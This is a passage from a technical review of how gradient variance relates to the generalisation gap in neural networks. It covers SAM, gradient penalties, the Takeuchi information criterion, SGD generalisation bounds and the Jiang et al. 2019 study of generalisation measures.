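This has the same form as the implicit penalty of SGD, with ρ/2 in place of η/4 and m in place of b. With one example per group, the variance has weight ρ/2, 128 times its weight with groups of 128. When the perturbation is computed from the full training set, the variance term disappears. Standard SAM, which divides the gradient by its norm, penalises ρ times the average unsquared norm of the group gradients. This average has no simple formula, but the variance also contributes to it.

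This could explain why several teams have found that SAM improves test accuracy more when m is smaller, and that perturbations from the full training set bring little or no improvement. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the variance term. At the end of training, they measured a gradient variance of 572 for SGD and 198 for SAM. They then treat tr(S) as close to the Hessian trace near a minimum, so penalising the variance would also penalise curvature. This approximation is doubtful for networks that fit their training data closely, but the measured drop in variance does not depend on it.

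Li, Zhang and Giannakis (*VASSO*, 2025) dispute that variance is the cause, based on experiments with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100. In one, they computed the perturbation from a different random batch of the same size. This kept the variance the same but removed almost all of SAM's advantage over SGD. Halving the size of that batch raised the variance and lowered accuracy further. In another, they added random noise to the gradient before computing the perturbation, and more noise lowered accuracy even after they retuned ρ.

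These experiments show that a noisier perturbation does not help by itself, but they do not refute Luo and colleagues' explanation. The variance penalty arises because the same examples supply both the perturbation and the gradient that follows it. In the version without division by the norm, the extra term in the update is ρ times the average of H_B g_B, where H_B is the Hessian of batch B's loss. This average includes the variance because H_B and g_B are correlated. If the perturbation comes from an independent batch, the correlation disappears and the average is H∇L, the same as for a full-batch perturbation. Independent noise also averages to zero. The variance explanation therefore predicts both losses in accuracy.

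Other findings in the same paper are harder to reconcile with the variance-penalty explanation. For a transformer trained to translate, smaller groups gave worse translations, even with a carefully tuned radius. Li and colleagues' method also improved on SAM in vision and language tasks, although it makes the perturbation steadier from step to step and so weakens the influence of the current batch. If the variance penalty were the whole reason for SAM's success, this weakening should have reduced accuracy.

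### Penalising gradients on purpose

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2020), in *Catastrophic Fisher Explosion*, tested whether a gradient penalty can replace a large learning rate. They trained networks with a learning rate 10 to 30 times below the best one, which lowered test accuracy by up to nine percentage points although training accuracy was close to 100%. They then added one of several penalties. One was the squared norm of the ordinary minibatch gradient. Another, the Fisher penalty, was the same quantity computed with labels drawn from the model's own predictions, as a cheap stand-in for the trace of the Fisher matrix. Three of their five settings illustrate the results:

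| Test accuracy | Best learning rate | Small learning rate | Small, with minibatch gradient penalty | Small, with Fisher penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, TinyImageNet | 54.7% | 52.6% | 56.4% | 56.7% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-100 | 45.9% | 36.9% | 47.4% | 49.9% |
| Simple convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 76.9% | 71.3% | 75.7% | 79.7% |

The Fisher penalty matched or beat the best learning rate in all five settings, and the minibatch gradient penalty did so in three. Combined with the best learning rate and data augmentation, the Fisher penalty still raised accuracy in four of the five settings, by about five points in two of them.

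When Jastrzębski and colleagues switched on the penalty later in training, final accuracy was significantly lower. In a separate experiment, they trained one network with strong regularisation and another with weak regularisation for 20 epochs, then continued each one eight times with weak regularisation. The runs with a small Fisher trace at epoch 20 tended to end at flatter minima, as measured by the Hessian trace, even though the rest of their training was the same.

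However, the Fisher penalty may have improved generalisation by slowing the memorisation of examples at odds with the rest, whether or not the minimum was flat. When the team replaced the labels of a quarter of the CIFAR-100 training images with random ones, the penalty raised VGG-11's test accuracy from 41.7% to 60.2%. It slowed learning on the mislabelled examples, which had larger gradients, more than on the correctly labelled ones.

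*Gradient Norm Aware Minimization Seeks First-Order Flatness and Improves Generalization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes a later method, GAM, which penalises the largest gradient norm within a radius ρ of the current parameters instead of the norm at that point. In the quadratic approximation at a minimum w, the gradient at w + δ is Hδ, so its largest norm within the radius is ρλ_max. The penalty therefore still measures curvature at the minimum, where the ordinary gradient norm is zero. GAM approximates the penalty with Hessian-vector products, and using it in one step out of ten gave similar accuracy with less than 25% extra computation.

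GAM raised the accuracy of SGD in 39 of the 40 comparisons in the paper's main CIFAR results. On the much larger ImageNet dataset, it raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 76.0% to 76.6%. The team also measured curvature for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. The accuracies below are for basic data augmentation.

| Training method | Test accuracy | Hessian trace | Top eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 78.3% | 1,573 | 20.8 |
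| SAM | 79.3% | 542 | 5.2 |
| SGD with GAM | 79.5% | 369 | 2.4 |
| SAM with GAM | 80.5% | 366 | 1.7 |

Both sharpness measures rank the four methods in the order of their accuracy, but the changes in sharpness are not proportional to the gains in accuracy. Adding GAM to SGD cut the trace by a factor of four and raised accuracy by 1.2 points. Switching from SGD with GAM to SAM with GAM barely changed the trace but raised accuracy by another 0.9 points.

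On noisy data from the two-weight model, Zhou and colleagues added the gradient variance itself, tr(S), to the loss. The weights moved along the valley towards the solution with the smallest norm, which is also the flattest, and came closer to it than with SAM. This penalty would take too much computation for large networks, so they changed the method. They find the direction in which the squared minibatch gradient norm grows fastest relative to the squared full-batch norm, move the parameters a short way in that direction, and update with the gradient computed there. The method thus seeks parameters whose loss stays low when a perturbation increases the disagreement between batches, which is not quite the same as seeking parameters with low gradient variance.

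Its gains over SAM were mostly small. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 93.6% to 94.1% for a ResNet-20 and from 95.1% to 95.2% for a ResNet-56. On CIFAR-100 it rose from 81.7% to 83.0% for a wider ResNet, but the ResNet-20 did no better than with SAM (71.3% against 71.4%). With 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels flipped at random, the wider ResNet's accuracy rose from 92.5% to 93.5%.

### Why a useful penalty can be a poor predictor

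These experiments change the training method and measure the effect on test accuracy. To predict the generalisation gap, a gradient statistic has to rank networks that differ in many other ways and were usually trained without a penalty. Penalising a gradient statistic can improve test accuracy even if the statistic fails to rank such networks correctly, as Cheng and colleagues warned for sharpness in general.

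A gradient penalty changes more than the quantity it penalises. The Fisher penalty lowered early gradient norms, led to flatter minima and slowed memorisation, and any of these could have raised test accuracy. The penalty's effect also depends on when it is applied. If the benefit comes from the first epochs, two finished networks may have the same gradient norm but very different generalisation gaps.

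Differences between architectures can also outweigh the effect of the penalty. Suppose a penalty reduces one network's gradient variance from 10 to 5 and its generalisation gap from 0.30 to 0.25. In a second, larger network, it reduces the variance from 40 to 20 and the gap from 0.20 to 0.15. Ranking all four versions by gradient variance would wrongly suggest that the first network has the smaller gap, with or without the penalty.

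## How gradient variance enters the generalisation gap

Gradient variance is linked to the generalisation gap in a way that does not depend on curvature. If the gradients of different examples point in different directions, a step that lowers the loss on the training examples will lower it less on new ones. The gap here is population loss minus training loss, and S, C and H are averages over the whole data distribution.

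### One gradient step

Suppose we choose parameters w without looking at the training set, for example by random initialisation. We then draw n training examples, compute their mean gradient g_train, and take one step of size η. To first order in η, the training loss falls by η‖g_train‖². The loss on a separate test set, whose mean gradient is g_test, falls by η g_test·g_train. The gap therefore grows by

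η g_train·(g_train − g_test).

Let G be the population gradient. The training set is a random batch of n examples from the distribution, so the identity for the squared norm of a batch gradient gives E‖g_train‖² = ‖G‖² + tr(S)/n. The test examples are independent of the training examples, so E[g_test·g_train] = ‖G‖². Subtracting one from the other gives

expected growth of the gap = η tr(S)/n.

The training loss falls faster than the test loss because the training gradient g_train includes the sampling error of the training set, and a step along that error lowers the loss only on the training examples. The Hessian does not appear, so curvature has no effect at this order.

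*SGD Implicitly Regularizes Generalization Error* (Roberts, 2021) derives this formula and a version for overlapping batches, which implies that the gap grows by the same amount when the step uses only b of the n training examples as when it uses all n. A smaller batch has a noisier gradient, with variance tr(S)/b, but only a fraction b/n of the training set shares that noise, so b cancels.

In the earlier example with loss ½(w − x)² and data of mean 0 and variance 4, the gradient variance is 4 at every w. With 100 training examples and a learning rate of 0.1, the first step widens the gap by 0.1 × 4/100 = 0.004 on average.

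### Why the formula fails after the first step

After one step, w has moved towards values that suit the training examples, so gradients on those examples no longer have the same distribution as gradients on new data. *Notes on "SGD Implicitly Regularizes Generalization Error"* calls this a key limitation. The argument could be repeated at every step if each step used fresh examples, but training normally reuses the same data many times.

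In the example, full-batch gradient descent from w = 0 approaches the mean of the training examples, and the expected gap after t steps is exactly 0.04 × (1 − 0.9ᵗ).

| Steps | One-step formula applied at every step | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.026 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 0.04 |

The gap stops growing because the training gradient goes to zero, even though the gradient variance is still 4. Adding up η tr(S)/n over a long training run would therefore overestimate the gap, here by a factor of ten.

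Roberts acknowledges that training and test gradients diverge as a model overfits. He adds a term for the difference between their means and suggests measuring this difference as an indicator of overfitting. The term's sign appears to be the reverse of what his general formula implies.

His main result connects the growth of the gap to the implicit penalty of SGD. He compares two full-batch steps with two SGD steps that each use half the data. On average, the SGD steps match full-batch steps on the original loss plus η tr(S)/(4n), a quarter of the gap's expected growth. This added term agrees with the penalty that Smith and colleagues derived, η/4 times the variance of the minibatch gradient, because a batch of half the training set has a gradient variance of about tr(S)/n. SGD thus tends towards parameters at which the next step would widen the gap less. The paper is purely theoretical,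 and its averages rely on the same independence assumption.

### The gradient signal-to-noise ratio

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Why Neural Networks Generalize Well Through GSNR of Parameters*, ask what share of the improvement on the training set carries over to new data. They divide the expected fall in test loss by the expected fall in training loss. For one small step, this is

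R = ‖G‖² / (‖G‖² + tr(S)/n).

They then express R through each parameter's gradient signal-to-noise ratio (GSNR), r = G²/S, where G is the parameter's mean gradient and S is its gradient variance. With a single parameter and n training examples, R = nr/(nr + 1). If r is 0.001, half of the improvement in training loss carries over to test loss with 1,000 examples, and 91% with 10,000. With many parameters, 1 − R is an average of 1/(nr + 1), weighted by each parameter's share of the fall in training loss.

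R can also be written as 1/(1 + N/n), where n is the size of the training set and N is the noise scale of McCandlish and colleagues, tr(S)/‖G‖². When N equals n, half of the improvement in training loss carries over to test loss. R depends on the mean gradient as well as the variance. If every mean gradient doubles while S stays the same, each step widens the gap by the same amount as before but reduces the loss about four times as much, so the model needs fewer steps to reach a given loss.

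Liu and colleagues do not require w to be independent of the data, but they assume that training and test gradients have the same distribution, which also fails once the model overfits. They tested the formula for R on MNIST with a small convolutional network, using full-batch gradient descent. For each setting they trained on ten separate training sets, and they varied three things:

- the size of the training set, from 1,000 to 15,000 images;
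- the share of random labels, from none to half;
- the number of channels in the network, from 6 to 20.

Early in training, the measured ratio was close to the predicted one in all these settings. The values became more scattered as training continued, but the measured and predicted ratios remained highly correlated even at epoch 2,500, when training had converged. The formula can therefore be used even late in training to tell which settings lose more of their improvement on new data.

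They also found that the average GSNR of deep networks rose early in training on the CIFAR datasets but stayed low when they randomised the labels. For a typical parameter, the share of examples whose gradients had the same sign rose from about 50% to about 56%. These results do not involve sharpness, but they fit the view that gradient variance relative to the mean measures how much gradients differ between examples.

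### The Takeuchi information criterion

The gap at the end of training requires a different calculation, which Takeuchi derived in 1976 for statistical models fitted by maximum likelihood. Let w* be the minimum of the population loss and ŵ the minimum of the training loss. At w*, the training gradient g is not exactly zero, because the training examples are only a sample. Its mean over random training sets is zero and its covariance is C/n, since C = S at w*.

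Suppose both losses have Hessian H near w*. For a displacement δ from w*, the training loss changes by

g·δ + ½δᵀHδ,

which is lowest at δ = −H⁻¹g. Moving from w* to ŵ therefore lowers the training loss by ½gᵀH⁻¹g. The population loss has no slope at w*, so the same move raises it by ½δᵀHδ, which is also ½gᵀH⁻¹g. At w* the two losses are equal on average, because w* does not depend on the sample. The expected gap at ŵ is the sum of the two changes:

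gap ≈ E[gᵀH⁻¹g] = tr(H⁻¹C)/n.

In the example with variance 4, H is 1, C is 4 and n is 100, so the criterion gives 0.04, the value at which the gap levelled off.

Half of the gap is the reduction in training loss from fitting the training set's sampling error, and half is the resulting increase in loss on new data. The derivation assumes a single minimum, an invertible Hessian and enough examples for ŵ to be close to w*. Neural networks generally violate at least the first two assumptions, since swapping two hidden units gives another minimum with the same loss, and the loss has almost no curvature in many directions.

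If H and C have the same eigenvectors, each direction contributes separately. A direction with curvature h and gradient variance c displaces the minimum by a random amount with variance c/(nh²), which adds c/(nh) to the gap. With 1,000 examples:

| Curvature h | Gradient variance c | Variance of displacement | Contribution to gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.00001 | 0.001 |
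| 100 | 1 | 0.0000001 | 0.00001 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The flat direction with noisy gradients contributes most, and the sharp direction with quiet gradients contributes least.

In the first two rows, gradient variance equals curvature and the contribution is 1/n. If C = H in every direction, H⁻¹C is the identity matrix and the gap is p/n, the number of parameters divided by the number of examples, whatever the sharpness. This is the penalty in Akaike's information criterion. Contrary to the usual argument for flat minima, the training minimum is displaced less in a sharp valley than in a flat one, and this exactly offsets the greater rise in loss for a given displacement.

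When the gradient covariance C equals the Hessian H, gradient variance equals the Hessian trace and so measures sharpness. But in that case neither quantity can explain why two models with the same number of parameters and training examples have different generalisation gaps.

### Linear regression with 20 parameters

One simple case is a linear regression with 20 parameters and 1,000 examples. Each input has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the others, the noise has variance 1, and the loss is half the squared error. The Hessian and C are both the identity matrix, so the criterion gives a gap of 20/1,000 = 0.02. For normally distributed inputs, the exact expected losses are 0.490 on the training set and 0.510 on the population.

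| Change to the data | tr(H) | tr(C) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | 0.02 |
| Inputs multiplied by 10 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.02 |
| Noise variance doubled | 20 | 40 | 0.04 |
| Both | 2,000 | 4,000 | 0.04 |

Multiplying the inputs by 10 divides the fitted weights by 10 and leaves every prediction the same. This rescaling makes the minimum 100 times sharper and the gradient variance 100 times larger, but it does not change the generalisation gap. Doubling the noise variance doubles the gap but leaves the Hessian trace unchanged.

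Gradient variance increases with the extra noise, but it also depends on the scale of the inputs. It is 50 times larger in the second row than in the third, although the generalisation gap is half as large. Among models here with the same input scale, it would rank the gaps correctly because of noise in the data, not sharpness, which is the same for all of them.

### The criterion measured on networks

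Thomas and colleagues first tested the criterion on small networks with one hidden layer, trained on 2,000 images from SVHN. They varied the number of hidden units from 8 to 100 and the share of random labels from 0 to 100%. The criterion matched the gap between test and training loss more closely than did Akaike's criterion or sensitivity, a measure based on how strongly the loss responds to changes in the input.

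They then tested the criterion on the larger collection of networks on which they had compared H, F and C. In scatter plots covering different architectures, datasets and training settings, the criterion followed the generalisation gap closely, while the Hessian trace followed it much less well. Both measures used the same Hessian, so the improvement must come from C and from how it combines with H.

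The Hessian of a network is nearly singular, so they inverted it only along eigenvectors whose eigenvalue was at least a thousandth of the largest. A lower cutoff sometimes made the estimates of the criterion very noisy, and a higher one made them far too low. The match between the criterion and the size of the gap therefore depends partly on the cutoff.

A more serious limitation is that H and C were computed on test data. The theory justifies this, because both matrices are defined over the whole distribution. But anyone with labelled test data can measure the gap directly, without estimating H or C. Gradients on test examples also depend on the model's errors on those examples, so C rises with the test loss almost by construction.

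The next table gives the calculated size of this effect for the regression with noise variance 1 and normally distributed inputs. The number of parameters increases down the table, while the number of training examples stays at 1,000. The third column uses H and C at the population minimum, and the last two use the fitted model.

| Parameters | Actual gap | Criterion, exact H and C | Criterion, training data | Criterion, held-out data |
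|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 500 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| 900 | 5.0 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 9.1 |

With 20 parameters, all the estimates agree. With 900, the estimate from training data is too small by a factor of 55 and makes the model look better than the one with 500, because a closely fitted model has small residuals on its own training examples. The models are in the right order under the held-out estimate, but only because C already includes the large test errors. The criterion's success on test data shows that noise and curvature together describe the gap well, but not that one could have predicted the gap from the training set.

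### The ratio of traces

The criterion takes too much memory to compute for ordinary networks. Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, estimate that even ResNet-8, a small image classifier, would need over 200 terabytes for the exact calculation. Thomas and colleagues therefore proposed two approximations. Replacing H with the Fisher matrix F lost almost no accuracy in their networks. The second approximation,

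tr(C)/tr(F),

needs no matrix inverse at all.

The ratio tr(C)/tr(F) is a reasonable substitute for tr(F⁻¹C) if C is roughly a multiple of F, as it was in the paper's trained networks. If C = αF and F has k eigenvalues that are not close to zero, then tr(F⁻¹C) over those directions is kα, while the ratio of traces is α. The ratio therefore omits the factor k/n, so it can rank gaps but not estimate their size. In the experiments it worked best for large gaps and tended to overestimate small ones. The missing factor also differed between datasets, so ratios from different datasets are not directly comparable.

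The ratio of traces is also inaccurate because it averages c/h over directions with weights proportional to curvature, so flat directions contribute little. Suppose a model has two directions, with curvatures 100 and 1, and the gradient variance equals the curvature in each. Raising the gradient variance of the flat direction from 1 to 100 multiplies the criterion by about 50, but the ratio of traces by only about 2.

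The ratio divides gradient variance by curvature, which is the opposite of using the variance as a proxy for sharpness. If gradient size predicted the generalisation gap only because it tracked curvature, dividing by curvature would remove its predictive power.

Naganuma and colleagues tested this on more than 5,000 networks, covering 15 combinations of architecture and dataset. Within each combination they varied the learning rate, its schedule and the momentum, and in some cases the weight decay. In the ten combinations with full-size images, the ratio of the mean squared gradient to the curvature ranked networks by their generalisation gap with a Kendall's tau between 0.47 and 0.88. Tau was 0.73 for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, for example, and 0.86 for ResNet-8 on CIFAR-100. The traces of H, F and C taken separately had no correlation with the gap in these experiments, so the mean squared gradient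 did not predict the gap on its own.

The other five combinations used very small networks on shrunken MNIST images, for which the team could also compute tr(F⁻¹C) in full:

| Network | Tau with tr(F⁻¹C) | Tau with tr(C)/tr(F) |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers | 0.38 | −0.31 |
| Three layers | −0.43 | −0.44 |
| Three layers, skip connections | 0.18 | −0.14 |
| Three linear layers | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Three linear layers, skip connections | 0.75 | 0.80 |

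The approximation reverses the sign of the correlation for two of the networks. For the plain three-layer network, even the full matrices rank the gaps mostly in the wrong order.

Naganuma and colleagues attribute the difference to how close a network is to the neural tangent kernel regime, in which a very wide network behaves almost like a linear model of its parameters during training. They approximate this closeness by the number of parameters per training example, which was below 0.1 in the failed cases and between 2.5 and 3,358 in the ten larger ones. This explanation is uncertain. The derivation of the criterion assumes many examples per parameter, but the ratio worked in networks with more parameters than examples. All the networks with few parameters per example also used the shrunken images, so the dataset could be responsible. Naganuma and colleagues, like Thomas and colleagues,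 estimated the criterion on held-out data, so the high correlations may partly reflect held-out errors contained in C.

### Bounds along the training path

The one-step formula and the Takeuchi criterion are approximations. Information theory gives upper bounds on the expected gap that hold for the whole training run, and gradient variance appears in these too. The starting point is an inequality that uses the mutual information I between the final parameters and the training set, which measures how much the parameters reveal about the examples:

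|gap| ≤ √(2R²I/n).

R limits how widely the loss varies between examples, in that the tails of the loss must be no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R. Any bounded loss meets this condition for some R.

For ordinary SGD, I can be infinite. Neu, Dziugaite and colleagues (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, get around this by adding imaginary normal noise to the parameters at every step, with standard deviation σₜ at step t. The noise exists only in the proof. It keeps the mutual information finite, and they then correct for the effect of removing it. Their bound is

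|gap| ≤ √((4R²/n) Σₜ (ηₜ²/σₜ²) E[Vₜ + Γₜ]) + D.

Vₜ is the mean squared distance between the minibatch gradient and the population gradient. During the first pass through the data it averages tr(S)/b, but later it also includes the difference between training and test gradients. Γₜ measures how much the accumulated noise would change the population gradient. D compares how much the noise would change the training loss and the population loss at the final parameters, and is small if those parameters lie in a flat region. More noise shrinks the factor in front of Vₜ but increases Γₜ and usually D.

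The bound requires that the examples are drawn independently from a single distribution and that the learning-rate schedule and choice of batches do not depend on the data. It therefore does not cover the common practice of lowering the learning rate when progress stalls.

Wang and Mao (2021), in *On the Generalization of Models Trained with SGD*, remove Γₜ and choose the best noise level. If the loss is twice differentiable and noise at the end of training would not lower the population loss, they obtain

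gap ≤ (3/2) · [(R²T/n) · Σₜ ηₜ² E[Vₜ] · E[tr(H)]]^(1/3),

where T is the number of steps, H is the Hessian at the final parameters, and Vₜ measures distance from a slightly different mean gradient.

This bound multiplies gradient variance by curvature, whereas the Takeuchi criterion divides it by curvature. The two are less contradictory than they look, because the bound also contains the learning rate. Multiplying the inputs of the linear regression by 10 multiplies both Vₜ and tr(H) by 100, but SGD then needs a learning rate 100 times smaller to follow the same path. These changes cancel in the bound.

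The bound is loose, as a rough calculation shows. With 50,000 examples, batches of 125, a learning rate of 0.1, R = 1, and a constant gradient variance of 500 and Hessian trace of 1,000 throughout training, the bound is about 7.6 after one pass through the data and about 160 after 100 passes. A classifier that assigns equal probability to ten classes has a cross-entropy loss of only 2.3, so the bound does not rule out any plausible gap.

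A loose bound could still rank models correctly by generalisation gap. Wang and Mao trained a one-hidden-layer network on MNIST and an AlexNet on CIFAR-10, varying the width and the amount of label noise. Their estimated bound rose and fell with the measured gap, and both decreased as the networks became wider. Wang, Gao and Calmon (2021), in *Generalization Bounds for Noisy Iterative Algorithms Using Properties of Additive Noise Channels*, report something similar for training methods that actually add noise. They say that their bounds, some of which contain the gradient variance, may be vacuous when calculated numerically, but find that they correlate highly with the gap.

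The effects of learning rate and batch size are harder to explain with these bounds. If nothing else changes, both SGD bounds increase with the learning rate and decrease with the batch size. Gomez-Uribe (2022), in *Studying Generalization Through Data Averaging*, trained a residual network on CIFAR-10 until it converged and found that the gap shrank as the ratio of learning rate to batch size increased. This does not contradict an upper bound, and a higher learning rate may also lead SGD along a path with lower gradient variance or to a flatter final point. Wang and Mao found that raising the learning rate moved the path and flatness terms in opposite directions, but the theory does not predict which effect is larger. Neu and colleagues consider it "entirely unclear" whether their quantities are the right ones, and note that their analysis does not explain why SGD would take paths on which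 these quantities are small.

The way gradient variance changes during training may be more informative than the bounds. Wang and Mao recorded it throughout training and found that, with noisy labels, it fell, rose and fell again. It first fell while training and test accuracy improved together. It began to rise at about the point where the two accuracies separated and the network started to memorise wrong labels, and it fell again once the network had fitted them.

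They also tried to prevent the rise by shrinking the minibatch gradient whenever its norm was larger than it had been a fixed number of steps earlier. On MNIST with 20% random labels in both the training and test sets, test accuracy stayed at about 80%, close to the maximum of about 82% possible with such labels. Without this clipping, the networks memorised the noise and the gap between training and test accuracy was much wider.

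## The Jiang et al. study of 2019

The theory in the previous section gives reasons to expect a link between gradient variance and the generalisation gap, but it does not establish how well gradient variance ranks ordinary networks by that gap when they differ in many settings at once. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues ran the first large test of this in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019). They trained more than 10,000 image classifiers and compared over 40 measures, based on the size of the weights, sharpness, the network's outputs or the course of training. In their main results, gradient variance at the end of training ranked the gaps moderately well, and they called it "surprisingly predictive". The correlation was weaker when they repeated the experiment, and it almost disappeared on a second dataset.

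### The networks

The networks consist of identical blocks, each with one 3-by-3 convolution, two 1-by-1 convolutions and dropout at the end. Jiang and colleagues varied seven hyperparameters and gave each one three values:

- batch size: 32, 64 or 128;
- dropout probability: 0, 0.25 or 0.5;
- learning rate: three values chosen for each optimiser, such as 0.01, 0.032 and 0.1 for SGD with momentum;
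- depth: 2, 4 or 8 blocks;
- optimiser: SGD with momentum, Adam or RMSProp;
- weight decay: none, or one of two strengths;
- width: 192, 384 or 768 channels.

Jiang et al. trained one network on CIFAR-10 for each of the 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. They ran this experiment five times and trained the same set once on SVHN, for a total of more than 10,000 networks.

The gap in this study is test error minus training error, where error is the share of images the network misclassifies. Almost all the networks classified more than 99% of their training images correctly, so the gap nearly equals the test error. A measure that predicts the gap here therefore also predicts test accuracy, though this is not true in general. The Takeuchi criterion instead concerns the gap in loss, which can be large for an overconfident network even if it makes few mistakes.

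Every network had batch normalisation because some did not reliably reach a low training loss without it. Before computing any measure, the team merged each normalisation layer into the convolution before it, using the stored averages. The merged network makes the same predictions and has well-defined per-example gradients. Merging also removes the arbitrary scale of the weights that feed into a normalisation layer, but gradient variance still depends on the scale of one layer relative to the next.

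The team did not use data augmentation. Networks trained on augmented images often could not fit them closely enough, and these networks consistently generalised better than the others. A measure could therefore have scored well merely by detecting which networks were trained with augmentation.

### Stopping at a fixed loss

Jiang and colleagues trained each network until its cross-entropy on the training set reached 0.01, and discarded any network that never reached it. If they had stopped every network after the same number of epochs, the networks that trained faster would have fitted the training data more closely, and the training loss alone could have predicted the generalisation gap. Comparing networks at equal loss is especially important for gradient variance, which tends to rise and fall with the training loss regardless of curvature.

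The losses were not exactly equal, however. Repeatedly computing the loss on the whole training set would have taken too long, so the team estimated it from 100 random minibatches. The final losses clustered around 0.01 with a long tail, and the small differences between them correlated with the generalisation gap.

### Kendall's tau and the granulated coefficient

A measure orders a pair of networks correctly if the network with the larger value also has the larger generalisation gap. Kendall's tau is the number of correctly ordered pairs minus the number of wrongly ordered pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 on average for a random one and −1 for a reversed one.

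A measure can get a high tau by tracking a single influential hyperparameter. In this study, deeper networks tended to have smaller gaps. Jiang and colleagues consider a hypothetical measure that ranks networks by depth and orders networks of the same depth at random. Its tau is 0.362, even though it could not help anyone choose a learning rate or a batch size. Two-thirds of all pairs differ in depth, so this tau means that the deeper network had the smaller gap in about 77% of those pairs.

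The granulated coefficient Psi is meant to detect this. It takes a group of three networks that differ in only one hyperparameter, such as dropout, and computes tau within the group. Suppose their generalisation gaps are 0.20, 0.17 and 0.15, and their gradient variances are 5, 6 and 3. Gradient variance orders two of the three pairs correctly, so tau is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. There are 729 such groups for dropout, one for each combination of the other six hyperparameters, and the average of their taus is the coefficient for dropout. Psi is the average of the seven hyperparameters' coefficients. The depth-only measure does very well on depth but no better than chance on the other six, so its Psi is 0.11.

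Tau compares all 2.4 million pairs of networks, and two networks picked at random differ in four or five hyperparameters. Psi uses about 15,000 of these pairs, less than 1%, and gives every hyperparameter the same weight, even one that barely changes the gap.

### The mutual information test

A measure can have a high Psi without explaining the gap. For example, raising the learning rate might reduce both gradient variance and the gap, without either affecting the other. Jiang and colleagues therefore added a test based on Verma and Pearl's algorithm for inferring causes from data. The algorithm keeps a link between two quantities only if they remain dependent no matter which other variables are known.

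For a pair of networks, let V_μ record which one has the larger value of the measure, and V_g which one has the larger gap. The mutual information between them is the amount by which knowing V_μ reduces the uncertainty about V_g. The test computes it for pairs whose values of some set 𝒰 of hyperparameters are already known, and divides by the uncertainty that remains about V_g:

I(V_μ; V_g | 𝒰) / H(V_g | 𝒰).

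The final score is the lowest value over all sets of at most two hyperparameters. For example, the number of parameters depends only on depth and width, so it adds no information once these are known for both networks, and its score is zero.

The mutual information adds to tau only when it is conditioned on hyperparameters. Without conditioning, it can be calculated from tau. For example, final gradient variance has a tau of 0.311, which means that it orders 65.6% of pairs correctly. This corresponds to a mutual information of 0.071 bits, and the study reports 0.0712. Even with conditioning, the mutual information ignores direction, so a measure can score highly by reliably ordering pairs the wrong way round.

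The test also gives only weak evidence of causation. It cannot condition on all seven hyperparameters, because these identify the two networks and leave nothing to predict. It conditions on at most two, so a measure that merely reflected some combination of three could still get a positive score. The team describe Psi as only a "small step" towards establishing causes.

### The results for gradient variance

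Jiang and colleagues measured gradient variance on the training set after the first epoch and at the end of training. The table gives the correlation with the generalisation gap when only one hyperparameter varies, followed by the two overall coefficients.

| Hyperparameter varied | End of training | After one epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.452 | 0.071 |
| Dropout | 0.119 | 0.378 |
| Learning rate | 0.427 | 0.376 |
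| Depth | 0.141 | −0.517 |
| Optimiser | 0.245 | 0.121 |
| Weight decay | 0.432 | 0.221 |
| Width | 0.230 | 0.037 |
| **Tau, all pairs** | 0.311 | 0.070 |
| **Psi** | 0.292 | 0.098 |

At the end of training, networks with larger gradient variance tended to have larger gaps, whichever hyperparameter varied. The tau of 0.311 means gradient variance ordered about 66% of pairs of networks correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The correlation was strongest when batch size, weight decay or learning rate varied, and weakest when dropout or depth did.

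Gradient variance after one epoch was nearly useless for ranking the whole collection, putting about 53.5% of pairs in the right order. This was mainly because deeper networks tended to have a larger variance at that stage but ended with smaller gaps. The stopping rule does not prevent this, since it makes the losses equal only at the end. When depth was fixed and only dropout or the learning rate varied, the early measurement worked fairly well, and for dropout it worked better than the final one.

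For comparison, the team also score an "oracle" that ranks the networks by their true gaps plus random noise. With a noise standard deviation of 0.05, or five percentage points of error, the oracle gets a tau of 0.438 and a Psi of 0.256. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it gets 0.241 and 0.136. Final gradient variance falls between the two on tau and slightly above the better one on Psi, so it is about as informative as knowing every gap to within five or ten percentage points.

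### Comparison with other measures

| Measure | Tau | Psi | Mutual information score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best sharpness measure | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.0544 |
| Sharpness-based bound | 0.400 | 0.398 | 0.0224 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.0240 |
| Final gradient variance | 0.311 | 0.292 | 0.0329 |
| Final training cross-entropy | 0.149 | 0.147 | 0.0040 |
| Gradient variance after one epoch | 0.070 | 0.098 | 0.0013 |
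| Spectral bound | −0.537 | −0.434 | 0.0359 |

The best sharpness measure in Jiang and colleagues' study ordered 74% of pairs correctly. It lets every parameter change by up to a fraction α′ of its own size and searches for the changes that raise the training error most. The sharpness is 1/α′, where α′ is the largest fraction at which the training error stays within about 10%. The measure covers a finite region around the solution and takes the scale of the weights into account. The sharpness-based bound instead uses the same perturbation size for every parameter and combines it with the length of the weight vector.

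The path norm contains no information about sharpness. To compute it, one squares every parameter, feeds the network an input of all ones, and adds up the outputs. The path norm ranked the networks slightly better than gradient variance did, although the difference in Psi is uncertain because the appendix gives 0.280 for the path norm instead of 0.311.

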